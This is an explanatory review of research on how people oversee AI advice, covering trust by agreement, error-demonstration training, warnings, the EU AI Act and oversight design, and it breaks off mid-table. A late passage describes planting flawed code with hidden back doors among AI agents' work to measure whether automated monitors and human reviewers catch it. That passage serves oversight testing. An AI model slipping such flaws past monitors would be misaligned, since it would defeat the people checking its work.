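Participants who received no feedback in the experiments by Jones and colleagues may also have judged the assistants by agreement. That would explain why they treated good and bad assistants alike, since both kinds agreed with them half the time.

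#### From the own field to other fields

The lawyer extends the same habit to fields she does not know. She assumes the tax answers she feels sure of are correct and estimates the chatbot's accuracy as the share of those answers it matches. She then applies that figure to medicine, where she has no confident answers to compare with the chatbot's.

The first part works well if she is a good judge of tax. Suppose each question has two possible answers, she is right in 95% of the cases where she feels sure, the chatbot is right in 80% of them, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 77% of the time (0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20), so her estimate is only 3 points too low. If she were right in 70% of those cases, they would agree 62% of the time, and she would underestimate the chatbot by 18 points.

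Confidence can be a very poor guide to accuracy. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, although the researchers had picked questions that people tend to get wrong. The lawyer's confident answers should be far more accurate than that in tax, but they might not be in medicine, for example about what a heart attack looks like. If she believes that a heart attack always causes crushing chest pain, she will mark the triage tool down whenever it correctly gives priority to a heart attack patient who has no chest pain.

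The last part, applying a figure from tax to medicine, can fail even if the figure is correct, because a model may do much worse in one field than in another. Lu and Yin warn about this kind of overgeneralisation. They tested people's use of agreement only within speed dating, so how far people apply it across subjects is still unknown. If they do, the result will be the opposite of amnesia, since the lawyer would also lose trust in the AI on medicine when it contradicts her about tax.

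Two further experiments show limits to the habit. In one, 466 people learned between the two parts that the model had been right about 50% or 80% of the first 20 couples. Its overall accuracy then affected how much they relied on it, and its earlier agreement with them no longer had a significant effect of its own. Participants who learned that a model was accurate even though it had often disagreed with them may have begun to doubt themselves.

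The other experiment, with 402 people, varied how sure participants felt when the model agreed or disagreed with them. If the model had agreed with them mainly where they felt sure, they relied on it less after it contradicted them on other points they felt sure of. If it had agreed with them mainly where they felt unsure, such contradictions made no clear difference. This evidence is weaker because the researchers had to leave out about a quarter of the participants to make the groups comparable. Lu and Yin suggest that people who feel unsure of a subject may not be alarmed enough when a model contradicts the few things they do know about it. For example, a hospital director who reads that the tool ranked an unconscious man as non-urgent might assume there was a medical reason.

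### When experts are wrong about AI

Experts can distrust AI without having seen it make a mistake. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) compared 70 people who worked in national security, mostly for the US government, with 301 members of the public. Everyone estimated a man's weight from a photograph and the chances of three events: that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of that year, and that Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union before July 2017. They then received advice described as coming from either other people or an algorithm, and could revise their estimates.

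Members of the public gave more weight to the advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, less than the 30% typical in studies of advice. On the three forecasts, the two groups were about equally accurate when the advice came from people, but the public was more accurate when it came from an algorithm, because the professionals had largely ignored the algorithm's advice.

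This design is close to a direct test. The same professionals judged advice on two questions in their field, the sanctions and Britain's departure, and on two outside it. But the main analysis pools all four, so it doesn't show whether they were more open to the algorithm where they knew less. They also never saw the algorithm make a mistake, so their resistance must have come from something else, such as confidence in their own judgement. A lawyer who votes against the triage tool might have the same motive, though someone who knew about the invented tax rule would be tempted to blame her vote on that.

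The loss of accuracy is real but rests on only three events. According to the advice, Tesla had a 20% chance of meeting its target, which it missed by 3,770 cars. The sanctions had a 12% chance and came two days before the deadline. On the scoring rule that Logg and colleagues used, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible, the advice averaged 0.68 on the three forecasts, worse than the 0.50 for answering 50% every time. If Tesla had delivered about 4,000 more cars, the professionals' resistance to the advice might have looked wise.

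Overconfidence is still a plausible reason for the habit that Lu and Yin describe. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) examines overconfidence among about 2,000 national security officials. The study is not about AI, but an official who is too sure of her own forecasts will count an AI's correct disagreements as errors, which gives her more supposed mistakes to hold against AI in general.

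Experts can also make the opposite mistake and accept bad advice in their own field. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. All had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the ChatGPT suggestions that some physicians received, and those physicians scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free suggestions. *Misplaced Trust* (2020), an older study of machine-learning advice, reports that people with different levels of knowledge followed incorrect recommendations even on tasks they would have got right alone.

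These results undermine the assumption that experts notice the AI's errors, which both amnesia and overgeneralised distrust depend on. A physician who accepts a flawed suggestion is not aware of any mistake that she could forget or generalise from. If she then trusts AI in law or finance, an observer who knew about the flawed suggestion might call it amnesia, but as far as she knows, the AI made no mistake. Researchers who want to test for amnesia would first need to check that their experts had caught the mistakes.

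### Errors that professionals meet at work

Such lapses also happen outside experiments. In April 2025 the law firm Latham & Watkins, representing the AI company Anthropic, used Anthropic's model Claude to format legal citations. According to *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), Claude introduced errors, which came to light in court. Lawyers can check citations, and a firm working for an AI developer had good reason to know that models make mistakes. *Hallucinating with AI* points out that almost anyone can spot absurd advice, such as putting glue on a pizza, but that false statements are easy to trust when they appear among accurate ones. A mostly correct list of citations is a good example.

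Neither this case nor *Clinco* shows what the lawyers later thought of AI in other fields. A court record contains what a lawyer filed and how the other side and the judge responded. It would look the same whether the lawyer became wary of chatbots for legal research only, turned against AI altogether, or decided to check citations more carefully without changing any opinion.

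## Training studies that show supervisors AI errors on purpose

A hospital can deliberately show nurses its triage tool's mistakes instead of leaving them to come across the mistakes by chance. A trainer could present a case in which the tool ranked a heart attack patient as non-urgent, or include a wrong ranking in a practice session and see who notices. Such an *error demonstration* is meant to reduce overreliance. It may make nurses better at telling wrong rankings from right ones (sensitivity), or only more likely to reject any ranking (criterion).

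In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on ways of displaying AI advice, the AI was right in 75% of cases. People followed 67.8% of its correct advice with the first display and 77.4% with the fourth, which was richer. But they also rejected less of its wrong advice with the fourth display, 35.4% instead of 43.8%. They were more willing to accept advice but hardly any better at judging it. Most training studies report either how much correct advice people follow or how much wrong advice they reject, but not both.

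### Failures in a simulated spacecraft

Psychologists in Berlin ran a series of experiments with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The system keeps the cabin's oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits until a fault occurs, such as a blocked valve or a broken sensor. An automated aid then raises an alarm, names the cause and proposes a repair. Operators can check the aid by calling up readings such as tank levels and gas flows. Each reading disappears after ten seconds, so the researchers have a record of what each operator looked at.

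In an early experiment in the series, described in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), some operators saw the aid make wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that it might fail. The first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not look for faults more often when the aid reported nothing. However, *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports that between 20% and 75% of operators in three early experiments followed a wrong diagnosis that came after a run of correct ones. Operators who followed it had generally checked less than those who caught it.

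Bahner and colleagues then tested the opposite failure, in which the aid misses a fault and raises no alarm. They told all 23 engineering students in their analysis that the aid could fail and to check it. For about half, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training. In the 100-minute main session, it missed two of 14 faults and misdiagnosed another.

| | Warning only | Warning and missed alarms in training |
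|---|---|---|
| Readings called up per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

Every operator had heard the warning, so the large difference between the groups at the first missed fault came from whether they had already experienced such failures in training. The difference was gone by the second missed fault, because one failure on the job had taught the operators who had only been warned as much as training had taught the others. In an emergency department, though, that first failure would harm a patient.

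Experiencing missed alarms did not change how operators treated diagnoses. Both groups called up about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. When the aid finally gave a wrong one, 74% of operators followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate effect, but its result mirrors the earlier one. Bahner and colleagues welcome the operators' ability to judge each function separately, but also conclude that trainers must demonstrate failures of every function.

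In the eight-gauge experiment, by contrast, one faulty aid made people depend less on the seven reliable ones. All eight aids did the same job, whereas raising an alarm and naming a cause are different jobs, which may explain why distrust spread only in the gauge experiment. A nurse who had practised on cases where an AI missed heart attacks might check patients more carefully when the AI raised no alarm, but still accept its wrong suggestion about treatment.

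The operators had learned to find faults by hand in a four-hour session, so they could tell from a reading whether the aid was right. Checking more improves a person's judgement only if she can interpret the extra evidence.

### One early failure

Reichenbach and colleagues gave 88 engineering students a similar task and tested them to make sure they could diagnose faults by hand. The researchers told all the students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that they should always check it. The aid then gave half the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. After a further five or 20 correct diagnoses, it gave all of them a wrong one.

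Two of the 44 people who had encountered an earlier failure followed the wrong diagnosis (4.5%), compared with nine of the 44 who had not (20.4%). Only 11 people made the mistake, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. It made no clear difference whether the earlier failure came after five or 20 correct diagnoses.

Reichenbach and colleagues do not report how often operators rejected correct diagnoses, and a group that had become suspicious of every diagnosis would also have caught the wrong one. General suspicion is a less likely explanation given how much the operators checked. Among people who worked through the longer session, those who experienced an early failure called up 97.4% of the readings they needed to check the diagnoses, against 92.0% for the others. Those readings would have shown them which diagnoses were correct.

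Operators could call up a reading without taking it in. Five of the 11 people who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at everything needed to refute it, but four of the five could not correctly recall afterwards what they had seen. Three of them said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, when it had been much too low. Similarly, a hospital that makes nurses open a patient's chart before they accept a ranking can tell from its records that they opened it, but not whether they read it.

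*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a research review, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias in novices or experts. The Berlin result is compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since two of the 44 trained people (4.5%) still followed the wrong diagnosis. Even so, a fall from 20.4% to 4.5% would be well worth a morning of training.

#### Whether early errors weigh more

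Reichenbach and colleagues also asked people how much they trusted the aid. After an early failure, trust dropped sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but checking stayed close to complete throughout, even after trust had recovered. Among people who saw their first failure at the end, trust rose over 20 correct diagnoses and then fell to slightly below its starting level. For trainers, the advantage of an early failure is that it changes how people work from the beginning.

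*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes studies by Nourani and colleagues and by Vered and colleagues in which people who saw an AI fail at the start followed its advice less afterwards. In Vered and colleagues' study, telling people about the AI's limitations did not stop them from following incorrect recommendations, but a bad first impression made them more reluctant to accept its advice. That reluctance could reflect better judgement or underreliance, and Vicente and Matute warn that a bad first impression can put people off an AI too much. The reluctance need not last, since people in the flood-defence experiment came to use an algorithm more after it had failed badly in the first round.

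### Warnings in place of demonstrations

A written warning costs much less than a training session. Vicente and Matute tested several warnings in three experiments with 616 people in total. Participants imagined that they were doctors and diagnosed a fictitious disease by judging whether a tissue sample contained more dark cells or more light ones. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples for them. It mislabelled ten, all with the same 60–40 split between the two colours, but correctly labelled the samples with the reverse split. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

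In the first experiment, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. In the other two experiments, everyone with AI help read that AI systems can reduce human error, and half also read that the systems are "not infallible", can be biased and can make wrong recommendations.

There were only two possible answers, so anyone who misclassified a sample the AI had labelled correctly was rejecting correct advice. The results therefore cover underreliance as well as overreliance. For the second experiment, the table averages two versions of the task.

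| Experiment and message | Followed wrong advice | Rejected right advice on mirror-image samples | Repeated the AI's error once it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 20% wrong | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| 1: 80% correct | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| 1: no figure | 29% | 5% | 19% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 6% | 14% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 6% | 28% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 5% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 3% | 24% |

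In the first two experiments, people who read a warning followed wrong advice much less often and rejected right advice only slightly more often. Their sensitivity (d′) on these samples was about 2.6 in the first experiment and 2.5 in the second, compared with about 2.2 and 2.1 for people who read no figure. These values are rough because they come from group averages, but they suggest better judgement, not just more suspicion.

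There is only weak evidence that stating an AI's error rate works better than stating its success rate. The "20% wrong" group did better than the "80% correct" group, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The only two groups that clearly differed were the "20% wrong" group and the group given no figure, in the second half of the samples with AI help.

The third experiment repeated the general warning, which this time made no significant difference while people had the AI's help. Warned or not, they did far worse on the samples the AI got wrong than a group who worked without AI and misclassified only 4% of those samples. After the AI was turned off, the unwarned group made significantly more errors than the group that never had AI help, but the warned group did not. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning still protected people at that stage. However, testing the warning's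 effect requires comparing the warned and unwarned groups with each other, and they did not differ significantly.

Knowing that the AI made errors was not enough to stop people from copying them. In the first experiment, people who had not read a figure for the AI's error rate estimated it at 22% on average. Their estimate was closer to the true rate of 17% than either informed group's, but they copied the AI's errors the most. In the third experiment, more than 80% of the people who had AI help said they had noticed errors.

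The participants could also see the cells for themselves, so a warning only had to make them look. The same warning on the triage tool's screen might help a nurse, but the lawyer would learn from it only that some rankings are wrong, not which ones.

### Teaching people where an AI fails

In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) tried to teach people which cases to leave to an AI. They assume that a person starts with a habit of using or ignoring the AI, then sees examples and applies the lesson of each to similar cases. Each example has a *radius*, which sets how similar a new case must be for the lesson to apply. If a case falls outside every radius, the person returns to the habit.

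Their algorithm chooses examples one at a time, each time picking the example and radius that would remove the most remaining error. If people never overgeneralise a lesson to cases it does not fit, which is a strong assumption, the chosen set removes at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the error that the best possible set would.

The researchers tested the method with 150 people recruited online, in three groups of 50. Participants answered questions about Wikipedia passages and could hand any question to a simulated AI. The questions covered 11 topics, such as films, music and soccer, and the AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on the others.

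The taught group practised on nine questions, each from a different topic. After answering, they saw the right answer, the AI's answer, two contrasting examples and some words typical of the topic, and wrote a rule for when to trust the AI. They then answered 15 questions without feedback. A second group practised on nine questions and viewed nine more, with the important words highlighted but without the contrasting examples. A third group received no teaching but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

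| | Chosen examples | Highlighted words | No teaching, AI's answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score (out of 100) | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Score on questions they kept | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Score on questions they handed over | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |
| Handed over when the AI was right | 60% | 47% | 61% |
| Handed over when the AI was wrong | 51% | 44% | 39% |

The last two rows are estimates based on the scores and how often people used the AI. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that teaching helped people recognise when to answer for themselves but not when to hand over to the AI. The taught group gave the AI more of the questions it would get wrong than the untaught group did, which appears to be an increase in overreliance.

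However, the untaught group had an advantage, because they could see the AI's answers and reject implausible ones. They could also press the button to save typing when they agreed with the AI. Comparing the two taught groups is fairer, because neither could see the AI's answers. The chosen examples seem to have helped people distinguish the AI's strong topics from its weak ones a little better than the highlighted words did, but still not well.

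The rules people wrote suggest why. Of the 50 people taught with chosen examples, half drew the right lesson, that the AI was good or bad at a particular topic. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad (that the AI was good at "people" when it was good at musicians), too narrow, or about the type of question. The other 11 wrote something irrelevant. People with accurate rules scored 62.8 overall and the others 53.5, though careful people may simply be better at both tasks. Even those with accurate rules gave the AI about 47% of the questions it would get wrong. A real chatbot's errors seldom follow topics so neatly, so its users would probably find it harder to draw the right lesson.

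#### Adding a description

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) tries to make the lesson easier by putting it into words. An algorithm searches for types of cases where people tend to make mistakes by using or ignoring the AI, and a language model describes each type, such as clear, uncongested highways at night. In training, people try one example of each type, learn whether they and the AI were right, and read advice on whether to use the AI in such cases.

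One task was to spot traffic lights in blurred photographs. People working alone were right 78.5% of the time, and the AI was right 79.0% of the time. With the AI's help, people without this training scored 77.2% and people with it scored 82.6%, a significant difference. Trained people used the AI's answer in 25.5% of cases, compared with 16.5% for untrained people. Because people and the AI were about equally accurate, using the AI more often at random would have left trained people at about 79%. The rest of the gain must come from choosing better when to use the AI or from getting better at spotting traffic lights.

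Practice may account for part of the effect. People whose training included examples and feedback but not the descriptions scored 80.4%. The difference of about two points between the two kinds of training could easily be due to chance.

In the second task, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the training had no effect (74.4% with it and 75.0% without). The AI scored much higher than people on these questions (72.9% against 52.8%), and it often expressed doubt in its explanations, which may already have helped people see when to be careful. In both tasks, even people without the training had read a card with the AI's accuracy overall and on different kinds of case, so they already knew something about its reliability.

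Direct instructions did no better. When trained people also saw on-screen instructions about whether to use the AI on each photograph, they used it in 66.5% of cases but scored only 79.9%. On the exam questions, people who received such instructions without the training scored 69.8%, about five points less than people who received neither, though the evidence that the instructions lowered scores is weak.

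*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) summarizes earlier research as showing that carefully designed training before people use an AI reduces inappropriate reliance. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) quotes a more cautious claim from another study, that tutorials in an appropriate form can help "some people". The results on traffic lights and exam questions fit this claim better.

### General knowledge about AI

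Courses in AI literacy usually teach how AI works in general, but a study led by Aalto University in Finland gives some reason to doubt that this makes people more careful. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* (2025) describes two experiments in which about 500 people, half of them using ChatGPT, answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Participants also estimated how well they had done and could earn extra money for accurate estimates. Those who used ChatGPT did better but overestimated their results, and people with higher AI literacy were more overconfident. Most users asked ChatGPT only once per question and accepted its answer.

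Someone who overrates the work she does with AI will see less need to check it. But the researchers measured AI literacy rather than teaching it, so people who know more about AI may have been more confident to begin with. The study also measured how people judged their own results, not how well they caught an AI's mistakes. The trial in which flawed ChatGPT suggestions misled physicians comes closer to measuring that. Those physicians were misled even though they had taken an AI literacy course, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

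Robin Welsch, one of the Aalto researchers, suggests that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with AI. For example, a nurse might understand how a neural network learns but not know that her hospital's tool misreads blank blood-pressure fields.

### Whether training transfers to another field

None of these studies tested whether showing people AI errors in one field improves their oversight of AI in another. The spacecraft experiments come closest, and in them the training did not carry over even between two functions of the same aid.

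Mozannar and colleagues report results for two topics that their nine examples did not cover. Taught people used the AI for 56% of questions on the covered topics and 47% on these two. Untaught people showed a similar drop, from 49% to 43%, so the topics themselves probably explain most of it. The researchers had also decided at random where the AI would fail, so its record on one topic was no guide to its record on another (*r* = 0), and people could not have applied the lessons to the two remaining topics.

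After the AI was turned off, Vicente and Matute showed people some samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. In the second experiment, people classified these samples in the direction of the AI's earlier error 59% of the time if they had read the warning and 66% if they had not. The difference could be due to chance, so there is no clear evidence that the warning stopped people from extending the AI's mistake to new cases.

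Two other interventions did change how people viewed a second system or a second kind of problem, though neither taught people to recognise errors. A note saying that algorithms differ made people expect fewer failures from another algorithm, and presenting an AI as a black box made fewer people use it for everything.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) says it is possible in theory to test for overreliance and underreliance together, for example by randomly varying whether the AI or the human does better. A study of transfer could do the same.

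In the table, the first figure in each pair is for people who received the training or warning and the second is for the comparison group.

| Study | Demonstration or warning | Change in overreliance | Change in underreliance | Transfer tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | Two missed alarms in training | First missed fault unnoticed: 18% and 80%. Wrong diagnosis followed about equally often | Not reported | Only to another function of the same aid; none found |
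| Reichenbach and colleagues | One early wrong diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis followed: 4.5% and 20.4% | Not reported | No |
| Vicente and Matute, experiment 1 | "20% wrong" message | Wrong advice followed: 13% and 29% | Right advice rejected: 7% and 5% | Only to ambiguous samples; no clear effect |
| Vicente and Matute, experiment 2 | General warning | Wrong advice followed: 17% and 30% | Right advice rejected: 6% and 6% | Only to ambiguous samples; no clear effect |
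| Vicente and Matute, experiment 3 | General warning | Wrong advice followed: 32% and 35% | Right advice rejected: 5% and 3% | Only to ambiguous samples |
| Mozannar and colleagues | Nine chosen examples with feedback | Handed over when the AI was wrong: 51% and 39% (comparison group saw the AI's answer) | Kept when the AI was right: 40% and 39% | Only to two untaught topics; inconclusive |
| *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* | Examples with feedback and descriptions | Not separated; accuracy rose in one task of two | Not separated | No |

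## What the evidence implies for the design of human oversight

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Lawmakers have worried more about overseers trusting AI too much than too little. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category for uses that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Companies that supply such a system must enable overseers to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. According to the text on the European Commission's website, they must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the risk that they will follow the output without thinking or trust it too much. The article has no matching clause about rejecting correct output.

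Making overseers aware that an AI makes errors is a modest aim. In one of the experiments on warnings, most people noticed that the AI made errors but still followed about a third of its wrong advice.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets a standard of competence only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, border control, migration and asylum. For other high-risk systems, Article 26 requires the organisation using them to choose competent overseers and give them training, authority and support.

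Article 4, on AI literacy, applies far more widely, but lawmakers weakened it in 2026, citing the burden on smaller companies among their reasons. It used to require organisations that supply or use AI to ensure that their staff knew enough about it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires them only to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", without guaranteeing that anyone reaches a particular level. This may not harm oversight much, because there is little evidence that general knowledge of AI helps people catch its errors.

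The new Article 4 took effect on 27 July 2026. Article 14 does not apply yet, because the same regulation postponed it to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A triage tool could fall into either group. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, the bodies writing the technical standards missed two deadlines in 2025 and have so far published one standard, on quality management. A European hospital that buys a triage tool today must therefore work out for itself how to oversee it well.

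### Whether required oversight can work

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 such policies and finds that people generally cannot do the checking the policies expect of them. The policies then create a false sense of security about algorithms that agencies perhaps should not use at all. Green would instead make institutions responsible by requiring an agency, before it uses an algorithm, to justify using it and produce evidence that its form of oversight works.

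Human oversight plausibly creates false security, because people expect fewer errors when they hear that a human makes the final decision. People can sometimes oversee algorithms. In the spacecraft experiments, operators who could read the gauges and had already encountered one failure nearly always caught the next wrong diagnosis. But the lawyer cannot oversee an algorithm when she has to judge individual patients.

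*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four conditions for an overseer to be effective: the power to change what happens, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and suitable intentions. The lawyer can use her vote to change what happens, but she lacks the relevant knowledge. A nurse may recognise a wrong ranking without having the authority to change it.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) address doubts like Green's in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They accept that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the means to prevent harm, and they propose dividing the work into layers. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct individual reports, a developer might watch for a decline in accuracy over many cases, and a compliance officer might order retraining. They would judge the whole arrangement by how much it reduces harm. The World Economic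 Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) similarly recommends that rules require a demonstrated ability to override the system, because a reviewer's presence alone proves little. Both publications describe what oversight would need to work, but a hospital would still have to test whether its own version works.

### Planting known errors

One test is to slip wrong rankings into a nurse's ordinary work and count how many she catches. Airports have done something similar for years. Real weapons seldom turn up in luggage, so security staff get little practice at spotting them. Many airports therefore project stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs onto the scans of some passengers' bags (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Many countries require this *threat image projection*, which gives screeners practice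 and identifies those who miss too much.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, want AI developers to test their own overseers by having someone plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, among the work of the company's AI agents. The test would measure the share of flaws that gets past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Outside testers have already planted flaws to test monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues also cite American clinical laboratories, which must process test samples alongside real patients' samples without being told the known results.

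Planted errors can also help estimate how many real ones reviewers miss. Suppose a nurse catches 70 of 100 planted errors and finds 21 real ones over the same period. If the real errors are as easy to spot as the planted ones, those 21 are 70% of the total, so the tool made about 30 and she missed about nine. The test needs a fairly large number of planted errors, because a nurse who catches 14 of 20 could have a true catch rate from about 46% to 88%.

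The estimate will probably be too favourable. Pistillo and colleagues point out that reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test, and Riz à Porta and colleagues found that some projected images look unrealistic. A hospital could make its test more realistic by reusing mistakes its tool has made.

Planting errors to test a nurse who checks an AI tool's patient rankings also distorts what she learns about the tool. If the tool gets 5 of 100 rankings wrong and the hospital adds 5 more wrong ones, she will see errors nearly twice as often as the tool makes them. The hospital should tell her soon afterwards which errors it planted, to correct that impression and to make sure no real patient waits because of a test. It should also count the correct rankings she rejects, because otherwise she could pass the test by rejecting everything.

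### Prompt feedback on a sample

Planted errors show how well the nurse catches mistakes, but to find out how accurate the tool is, the hospital has to compare its real rankings with what turned out to be wrong with the patients. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that physicians often never learn whether a diagnosis was right. Yet in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, an AI's record had a clear effect on how much people relied on it only when they received feedback.

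The hospital could have a senior doctor review a random sample of rankings each week and send the results to the nurses and the board. If the doctor reviewed only complaints, she would miss errors that patients never noticed and would not know how many rankings were correct.

A small sample gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. Five errors in 100 rankings are compatible with a true rate of roughly 2% to 11%, so the board could not be sure that the rate was below the 10% at which checking was worthwhile in the earlier example. Twenty errors in 400 narrow the range to about 3% to 8%. Even 400 rankings are too few to test how well the tool detects rare emergencies. If one patient in 50 is having a heart attack, the sample will contain about eight of them, and a tool that misses 30% of heart attacks has a 6% chance of getting all eight right. The hospital should therefore also check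 how the tool ranked every patient whom doctors later diagnosed with a heart attack.

Feedback takes up doctors' time and can cause an overreaction. In the speed-dating experiment, people who followed one piece of bad advice from the AI relied on it too little when judging the next couple. Nurses might react more moderately if each error report included the tool's total for the month, though that would need testing.

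### Error rates by field and by system

Even an accurate average error rate can lead a board to the wrong decision. Suppose the triage tool does badly when nobody has entered a patient's blood pressure. As in the earlier example, a check costs one unit and always catches a wrong ranking, and a missed one costs ten.

| Patients | Rankings | Wrong | Loss with no checks | Loss with every ranking checked |
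|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure recorded | 900 | 27 (3%) | 270 | 900 |
| Blood pressure missing | 100 | 30 (30%) | 300 | 100 |
| All | 1,000 | 57 (5.7%) | 570 | 1,000 |

A board that saw only the 5.7% would leave all the rankings unchecked and lose 570 units. If it also saw the breakdown, it would have nurses check only the patients with no blood pressure reading, which would reduce the loss to 370 units. Separate figures for each AI product also help, because without them one faulty product can lower reliance on sound ones.

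Direct figures on a tool's errors also reduce the harm done when people wrongly carry over a judgment from another field. If the lawyer assumed that her chatbot and the triage tool were completely linked, she would start with a 63% chance that the tool was shaky, compared with 30% if she assumed no link. Suppose a review then finds two errors in 40 triage rankings. By Bayes' rule, the first estimate falls to about 4% and the second to about 1%. After only 40 relevant cases, her interpretation of the chatbot's invented tax rule makes little difference to her estimate.

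Breaking the figures down leaves fewer cases in each group, which makes each rate less certain, and an update to the tool can make them all outdated. The supplier may also have chosen favourable figures. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) recommends that organisations using AI agents secure audit rights, including access to incident records and independent review. The hospital could also require the supplier to disclose known failures. From December 2027 at the earliest, the amended AI Act will generally require a supplier to disclose its system's "known limitations and failure modes" to a company that takes over legal responsibility for the system.

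### Pairing a generalist with a specialist

The lawyer can ask whether the sample was random and who has the authority to switch the tool off, but she needs an emergency nurse or doctor to tell her whether a ranking was wrong. Gaube and colleagues describe a similar division of labour for an AI tool that checks brain scans for bleeding. A senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, while a clinical safety officer watches for changes in the tool's performance.

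They propose this arrangement without testing it. The carry-over experiments support it only indirectly, by showing how badly people judge AI when they cannot check its answers. The two-person rule in Article 14 is not a close precedent either, because it requires two competent people to verify the same match, which guards against one person's lapse but does not make up for missing knowledge.

Two checkers are also less independent than they look. If each catches 70% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 9%, but if they overlook the same errors, they miss 30%, as many as one checker would miss alone. The specialist should therefore record her own view of a patient before she sees the tool's ranking or hears what the lawyer thinks of AI.

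Specialists also have biases. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a study in which experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. If the hospital's specialist reports that the tool is often wrong, the lawyer should ask how many of those errors another doctor confirmed. The specialist's skill may also fade if the tool does most of the ranking. The World Economic Forum recommends regular practice without AI, as pilots practise flying without autopilot.

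### Systems that decline to answer

If a tool withheld rankings that were likely to be wrong, the overseer would not have to detect those errors. In the blood pressure example, not ranking the 100 patients with missing readings would remove 30 of the 57 errors and leave an error rate of 3% among the rest. Nurses would have to assess those 100 patients themselves, but they should be checking them anyway.

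Such *abstention* also changes how people treat the advice they still get. Wolczynski and colleagues had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions with an AI's help. Some received advice on every decision. The rest were told that the AI would advise them when its input was likely to help, and it withheld advice on two of the middle four decisions. The researchers then measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions.

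| How people rated their own financial skill | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention affected the two groups differently, and the difference was statistically significant. The small fall among less confident people could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues think that constant advice tires people who trust their own judgement, because they have to keep weighing one against the other. Confident people did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained, but the researchers estimate that this accounted for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points.

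The experiment cannot show whether abstention improves oversight. The AI's advice was always right, so accepting more of it could do no harm, and the researchers chose at random when the AI would abstain. A real tool that abstained at random would make nurses more receptive without being any more accurate on the patients it did rank, so they might accept more of its wrong rankings as well as more of its right ones. Before the board counts abstention as a safeguard, it should compare the tool's error rate on the rankings it gives with its error rate on those it withholds. The supplier can measure the second rate by making the tool rank those patients in a test.

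### What the lawyer should ask for

The lawyer needs figures from the hospital rather than impressions of AI before she votes to change how much the nurses check. She could ask for a trial in which nurses rank patients as usual while the tool ranks them in the background. This would give error rates for both without putting patients at risk.

| What to ask for | Grounds for lighter checks | Grounds for heavier or different checks |
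|---|---|---|
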